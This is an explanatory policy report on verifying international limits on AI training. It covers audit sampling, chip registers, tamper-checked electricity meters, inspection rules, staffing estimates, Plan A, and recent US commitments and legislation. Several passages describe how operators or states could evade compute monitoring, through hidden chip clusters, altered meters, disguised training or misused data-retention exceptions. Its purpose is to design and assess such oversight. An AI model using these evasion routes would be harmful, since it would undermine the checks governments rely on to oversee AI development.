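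Sampling reduces the number of people whose conversations are exposed. If an auditor reads 300 conversations out of a million, the other 99.97% stay private. But such a small sample would probably miss a rare banned use, and sampling doesn't protect the people whose conversations are read. The sealed room described earlier would protect them better because only machines would read the text, but someone would have to pay for the guards, the machines and the repeated computation.

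Deletion limits what a future thief or government can find. If the verifier in the design by Cankaya and colleagues had to choose its samples within a week, an operator with 100,000 GPUs could then delete the rest, and would need to store at most about 24 petabytes at a time instead of 1,260 for a full year. But nobody could then test a whistleblower's claim about something that happened six months ago. A verifier also can't easily prove that it has deleted its own copies.

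Some customers already have contracts under which an AI company doesn't retain their data. The compute log proposed by Dean and Larsen leaves out these customers' transcripts, so an auditor can see how much compute was used but not what it was for. Dean and Larsen apply the same exception to internal use, which seems too generous, because a company could hide research by promising not to retain its own employees' prompts. It would be safer to limit the exception to outside customers and verify that they are independent of the company.

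These contracts also conflict with network recordings. If the company deletes a customer's prompt immediately, it can't later show which data produced the hash. The customer could keep a copy, or the company could hold the encrypted data for a few days before deleting it. Either solution would require new contracts and weaken the original promise.

### Does more assurance always expose more secrets?

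In August 2026, Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argued in War on the Rocks that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven nuclear inspections a year was partly about spying, because inspectors looking for signs of a test might also see military secrets. The two sides failed to agree on a complete test ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspections.

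Daley expects the same conflict over AI to develop in a loop:

1. A government fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter monitoring.
4. Stricter monitoring requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

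Monitoring can reveal secrets such as how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centers do national security work. Better AI could increase this risk, because software that finds a forbidden training run in the monitoring data can also find other secrets. A government also has to consider what future software might find in data that its rival has stored.

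The third step is the political use of real technical uncertainty. In the nuclear debate, opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology and on how the country built the cavity. Similarly, an opponent of an AI treaty could cite the worst case in Kimpson and colleagues' range for hidden computation, 1.16 times a chip's capacity, while a supporter could cite 0.059, which assumes conditions that nobody can yet guarantee.

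Daley wants designs in which the inspected party can verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, a property he calls "filterability". He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a rival state.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work too, but they conclude that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centers verifiable. Their approach would use special recording hardware and a data center that both sides have checked, where computers would test the evidence without revealing it.

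If such a design worked, it would break the first step of Daley's loop for prompts, weights and training data. Suppose a verifier increased its sample from 300 records to 3,000. It could then detect a share of false records ten times smaller with the same confidence. This would take more computing time, but the verifier would receive at most 2,700 more yes-or-no verdicts. With an honest operator, almost all of these would be the same, so they would reveal very little secret information.

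The design doesn't keep capacity or location secret. A verifier can't confirm that a country has declared all its chips without learning how many there are, and inspectors who visit a site know where it is. A sealed container could hide the location of some military chips, but this is highly speculative. Daley's argument is therefore much stronger for a chip inventory than for checks on individual jobs, and an inventory is the main defense against hidden sites.

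Exposure also depends on who receives the data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that would register clusters above 16 H100s, would give the United States and China the declarations, monitoring data and inspection results for their own separate verification efforts, which would build on their intelligence services. Each side could then check the evidence itself, but the evidence would also go to the agencies best at extracting secrets from it. A treaty could reduce this risk by sharing only the verdicts, if both governments were willing to trust them.

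### Is this a surveillance state?

Some critics object to monitoring AI chips at all. Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, would track AI chips so that neither side could secretly break the agreement. Critics called it an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that its rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation:

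- Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers would need permission to resell their chips.
- Data centers that train AI would publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim to run.
- Eventually, either government could stop the chips from working.

Alexander compares this with the US rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies must register and pass inspections, but a 30-day supply of Xanax costs only $14, and most people who don't make or use these drugs never notice the rules. He admits the rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. For AI chips, he guesses that prices would rise by a few percent. He also accepts that Plan A would bring a real loss of freedom, because it would ban training new models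 with public weights after 2030, though enforcing the ban would not require watching individuals.

The comparison with ordinary regulation works well for factories, chip sales and building inspections, which involve a small number of large companies. It is harder to find a precedent for the power to switch off another country's chips. The comparison is also weaker for what happens inside a data center. Ordinary regulation does keep some records on individuals. For example, pharmacies have to enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can read. But a compute log that included conversations would contain far more about people than a list of their prescriptions.

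US law might stop the government from demanding such a log. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article, distinguishes records of use from content. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it doesn't cover the phone numbers a customer dials, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to apply the same rule to the amount of computing power a customer buys. The amendment would probably protect content that a customer has encrypted, though courts have not settled the question for data stored in the cloud.

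Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer services in which they can't read a customer's data. Lu argues that forcing them to build a way to read it would probably violate the First Amendment's ban on compelled speech. The 2024 draft rule for cloud providers is a difficult case because it covered models that could help with cyberattacks, and a provider might have to look at a customer's work to identify one. Providers can count operations without looking at that work. Lu acknowledges that the less information regulators receive, the less useful the monitoring may be.

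*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay that criticizes proposals to monitor AI engineers and researchers, also argues for rules based on hardware. It calls them by far the most feasible restrictions that don't severely override individual rights, and notes that a limit measured in FLOP can apply to all companies equally.

Alexander's reply is also convincing for the phones and laptops people own today. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary devices don't contain one. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

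This could change as chips get cheaper. Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. At that rate, a chip as fast as an H100 would cost about $2,300 in eight years, and a rule that covered every chip of that speed would apply to many home computers. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would take longer to reach home computers, because that much computing power costs $640,000 at Alexander's price and would still cost more than $4,000 after 14 years.

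If consumer hardware production seems on track to roughly double, Plan A suggests limiting it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so they can't train AI. Alexander expects this to happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or earlier if AI causes an economic boom. He points out that people still wouldn't need a license to own a laptop.

A chip that blocks certain calculations on its owner's computer would be more intrusive than an inspector in a data center. Graphics and AI use much of the same arithmetic, so the chip might need a detector to tell them apart. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested wrongly flagged 3.1% of the 30-second stretches that involved no training. At that rate, a detector would interrupt the owner about once every 16 minutes. Manufacturers could instead limit a chip's memory or its links to other chips. This would need no detector, but it would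 make the hardware worse for some permitted uses.

Governments could avoid monitoring individuals by raising the threshold as hardware gets cheaper. But better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Harack and colleagues assume that this progress may be rapid. If it is, governments may eventually have to choose between leaving some dangerous training unmonitored and monitoring computers that ordinary people own.

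## What would governments have to build and agree on first?

Governments may not have to decide about home computers until the 2030s, but an agreement to limit training would need working equipment from its first day. As of December 2026, much of that equipment doesn't exist. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then allow the data centers to restart.

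David claims no expertise, but the distinction is sound, because it's much easier to check that a building is off than what it is computing. Suppose a treaty shut down the 100,000-chip facility, which draws about 145 MW at peak, and allowed it 1% of that for lighting, security and maintenance. If the operator diverted all of it to computing, it could run about 1,000 H100s, far too few to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a practical time. An ordinary electricity meter would be enough to check this. But the shutdown would also stop the building from serving customers.

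This helps explain why people disagree about whether verification is ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work on site alongside company staff, question them, and examine the machines and digital records, which would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the risk consultancy Gladstone AI, disagrees. He tells Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped does not exist today. Inspectors with full access could check a lot at a known site, but that access would expose what a rival state most wants to hide, and it wouldn't reveal a secret site.

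### What exists and what is still a design

| Method | What exists in December 2026 | Time estimate or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, company records, satellite images | Working methods | Usable now at large, known sites |
| Network recorders at the edge of a site | Commercial recorders and a simulated gateway | A few months to demonstrate the gateway |
| Power probes on chips | Tests on single machines | Tests on whole clusters |
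| Facility meters that look for the rhythm of training | Suitable meters, and a detector that works on simulated readings | A trial at a real data center |
| Proofs of which model answered | Research prototypes | Proofs for models as companies normally serve them |
| Taps on storage links | Design | Within a year |
| Taps between pods | Design | Several years |
| Chips with a guarantee processor | Design | 3.7–7.9 years |

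The estimates for network equipment come from Cankaya, and the estimate for chips comes from Petrie and Aarne. If a manufacturer started work on the new chips in January 2027, those chips would replace the old ones in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034.

Estimates of how long a complete system would take to build vary. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of one policy plan, gives 1–2 years for the verification technology, while Harack and colleagues expect a few years of serious effort. The time needed depends heavily on how many people work on the problem, and few currently do. About 40 people attended a workshop that Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes as the first of its kind on AI treaty verification. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a broader workshop in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop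 2026*.

A prototype can also be far from something a government could rely on. Anthropic published the code for FlashProve, its system for proving which model wrote an answer, so anyone can start checking it. But Help Net Security reports that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the formally verified protocol and the program that runs), and that Anthropic doesn't promise they all match. Someone has to compare the formal statements by hand. A rival government would want its own experts to do this and to repeat it after every update.

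### From a register to a working monitor

Under an agreement, each operator would first declare the address, owner, power capacity, chips and main users of every site. A small office could compare these declarations with chip makers' sales, customs records and electricity contracts, provided it had the legal power to demand those records. This step needs no new hardware, and it shouldn't wait for the other steps, because every month factories ship more chips that someone would later have to trace.

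Inspectors would then test the register. If 1% of the listed chips did not exist, a random sample of 300 would probably include at least one of them, as with traffic records. At Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 chip inspections per person a year, a team of ten would need about 11 days to check the sample. The sample can't reveal chips missing from the register, so inspectors would also have to choose racks in the building and look up the chips' serial numbers. They would need access to every room, permission to open servers, and spare servers to replace any they disturb.

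The next step is to install the instruments. A site like Meta's 150 MW data center would need 60 electricity meters for its main switchboards, along with cameras, seals, and splitters on the outgoing cables. Electricians and network engineers from both sides would have to watch the installation.

The two sides can use spare instruments both to replace broken ones and to check for tampering. Suppose they buy 90 meters, choose 30 at random to take apart, and install the other 60. If someone had altered nine of the 90, the chance of finding at least one altered meter would be about 98%, assuming a laboratory could recognize the alteration. If someone had altered only one, the chance would be one in three, so the inspectors would have to keep removing meters at random for as long as the agreement lasted.

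The monitor then needs a record of normal operation. Kimpson's electrical current probe flagged at least 99.9% of training stretches on the one chip tested, including those disguised in five ways, but only when it had a good recording of the permitted work. Making and testing that recording takes people who understand both AI software and electrical measurements, and the operator would have to give them access to its code and machines for a few days. The verifier would also need its own machines to rerun declared jobs, with the same types of chip or at least chips that can reproduce the results.

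Permanent guards could require more people than all of this. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for leave, or ten if both sides staff it. One jointly staffed post at each of the estimated 335–1,325 data centers above 10 MW would require roughly 3,000 to 13,000 people. Many of those data centers contain few AI chips, and cameras could replace some guards, but a treaty that covered every large data center would still need a much bigger staff than the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectorate.

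### Who may order an inspection?

The 60 meters at a site like Meta's could produce about 22 false alarms a year, even if the facility detector works as well as it did in simulations. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States demanded a quota of seven inspections a year. If each alarm used up one inspection, this one site would exhaust that quota in less than four months.

The verifier therefore has to resolve most alarms without a site visit. It could first check whether the instrument was faulty and ask the operator which job was running. It could then compare the answer with the logs and network records from that time, and rerun part of the job. A visit would be necessary only if the alarm remained unexplained.

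Governments would have to agree in advance on who decides whether an explanation for an alarm is good enough. A government that can order inspections alone can use them to spy, but if both governments have to consent, the one under suspicion can refuse. A neutral body could decide, but both sides would have to trust its staff. A reasonable compromise would be an automatic right to inspect when an alarm stays unexplained after a fixed number of days, plus a small quota of inspections that need no stated reason. The quota would let a government act on a tip from an employee or a spy when disclosing the tip could reveal who gave it.

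The deadline has to be short because the largest sites could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within days. A committee that took two weeks to decide would be too late to stop such a run. Inspectors could still find evidence of it, but only if the rules required the operator to keep its logs and stored data from the moment an alarm went off.

Within a country, a regulator could order inspections under ordinary law. The Trump administration has shown little interest in creating such a regulator for AI. Sriram Krishnan, its departing AI adviser, said that a central agency for approving models was "never, never going to happen under President Trump", according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #176 Part 2*.

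### Plan A: count the chips and monitor them together

The AI Futures Project released Plan A, a proposal for joint US–Chinese regulation of AI chips, in July 2026. The two governments would begin with registration, inspections and monitoring, and later add on-chip software for halting work. That order fits the development times, because inspectors can start counting existing chips years before new ones become common.

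*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* describes a plan that assumes the world has about ten years before people can assemble large amounts of computing power that nobody can track. The plan forecasts that AI will grow rapidly in the early 2030s and then pause mid-decade, at the level of human geniuses, while researchers work on making it safe.

The same summary says that Plan A would track 98.5% of chips, which is ambitious because Epoch AI's data currently identifies the owners of only 78%. But the untracked 1.5% of today's 20.2 million advanced chips would still be about 300,000 chips. If all of them were in one hidden cluster and as fast as those in the 29-day example, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. The target makes more sense for keeping any secret project far behind the monitored ones than for ruling out every run above a fixed threshold.

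Scott Alexander worked on Plan A, so his reply to the complaint about surveillance, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, isn't an independent assessment. Most other objections to a plan of this kind concern China. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* overstates the problem when it argues that a slowdown agreement with China would be inherently unverifiable because no inspectors could check companies there. They could if China agreed to let them in, but it's less clear why it would. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies and policymakers believe runaway self-improvement in AI is a long way off. They worry more about social stability and political control, and Chinese companies want to catch up with American ones.

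Remote shutdown would be even harder to accept. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that China already distrusts Western verification technology, and cites a 2025 dispute after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Plan A would give China the same power over American chips, which would make the arrangement fairer but also give Americans a reason to oppose it.

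### The Institute for Progress: prepare before setting limits

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether a slowdown is worthwhile at all. They see evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this automation would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. They therefore look for steps that have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears. The steps should also avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

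Developing verification technology is one of their seven areas for action. It is meant to make agreements possible between parties that distrust each other, and it doesn't require deciding now whether to sign one. They warn that their preferred way of slowing down will be impossible if nobody prepares for it now. They also fear that, without preparation, a public backlash could lead to badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centers.

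Engineers need to know what they must verify. Checking compliance with a ban on large training runs requires a different monitor than measuring how much computing power a company uses for automated research. But much of the equipment would be the same, since nearly any rule requires protected instruments and a way to check which code ran. A government could pay for those parts before it settled the rule.

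Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, but that could just as easily convince China that verification is a way to keep it behind. Preparation may also come too late if it has no deadline. Harris expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI disaster, and they would then have to use whatever was ready at the time.

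The United States might also be able to act without a deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6–7 months behind, and would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. By this reasoning, an American slowdown would also give Chinese companies less progress to build on. The United States would still lose a sizable part of its lead if it limited computing power. But a rule that applied only to American companies could rely on records, audits and courts, and wouldn't require inspectors in China.

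Registering chips and testing instruments at a few volunteer sites would suit both plans, and neither step commits a government to limiting training.

### What governments and companies have promised

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 does not provide for monitoring of compute. Zvi reproduces its text, under which each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor the abilities and behavior of its models.
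2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the board that oversees all of this.

The auditor's job is to assess the company's controls. The accord requires no one to report training runs, count chips or admit inspectors to data centers. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, attended but did not visibly sign. The accord is voluntary, and when a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

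It may still help indirectly. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Zvi considers close to an antitrust waiver in practice, though not in law. They could use those meetings to agree on a common way to count computing power. Zvi reports in *AI #197* (early December) that OpenAI has separately announced it will allow at least some form of embedded outside evaluators.

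The US–China dialogue doesn't amount to monitoring either. The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. After the summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. As reported, these arrangements let the governments talk and warn each other about accidents, but give neither the right to count the other's chips or install a meter.

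Congress could go further. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty covers how much computing power a company uses. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees possible bipartisan majorities after the November elections for stronger export controls and perhaps for whistleblower protections, both of which would help a verifier. A strong standalone AI bill would be harder to pass over a Trump veto. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so even if they all voted together, they might need as many as 40 Republicans in the House and would need 11 in the Senate.
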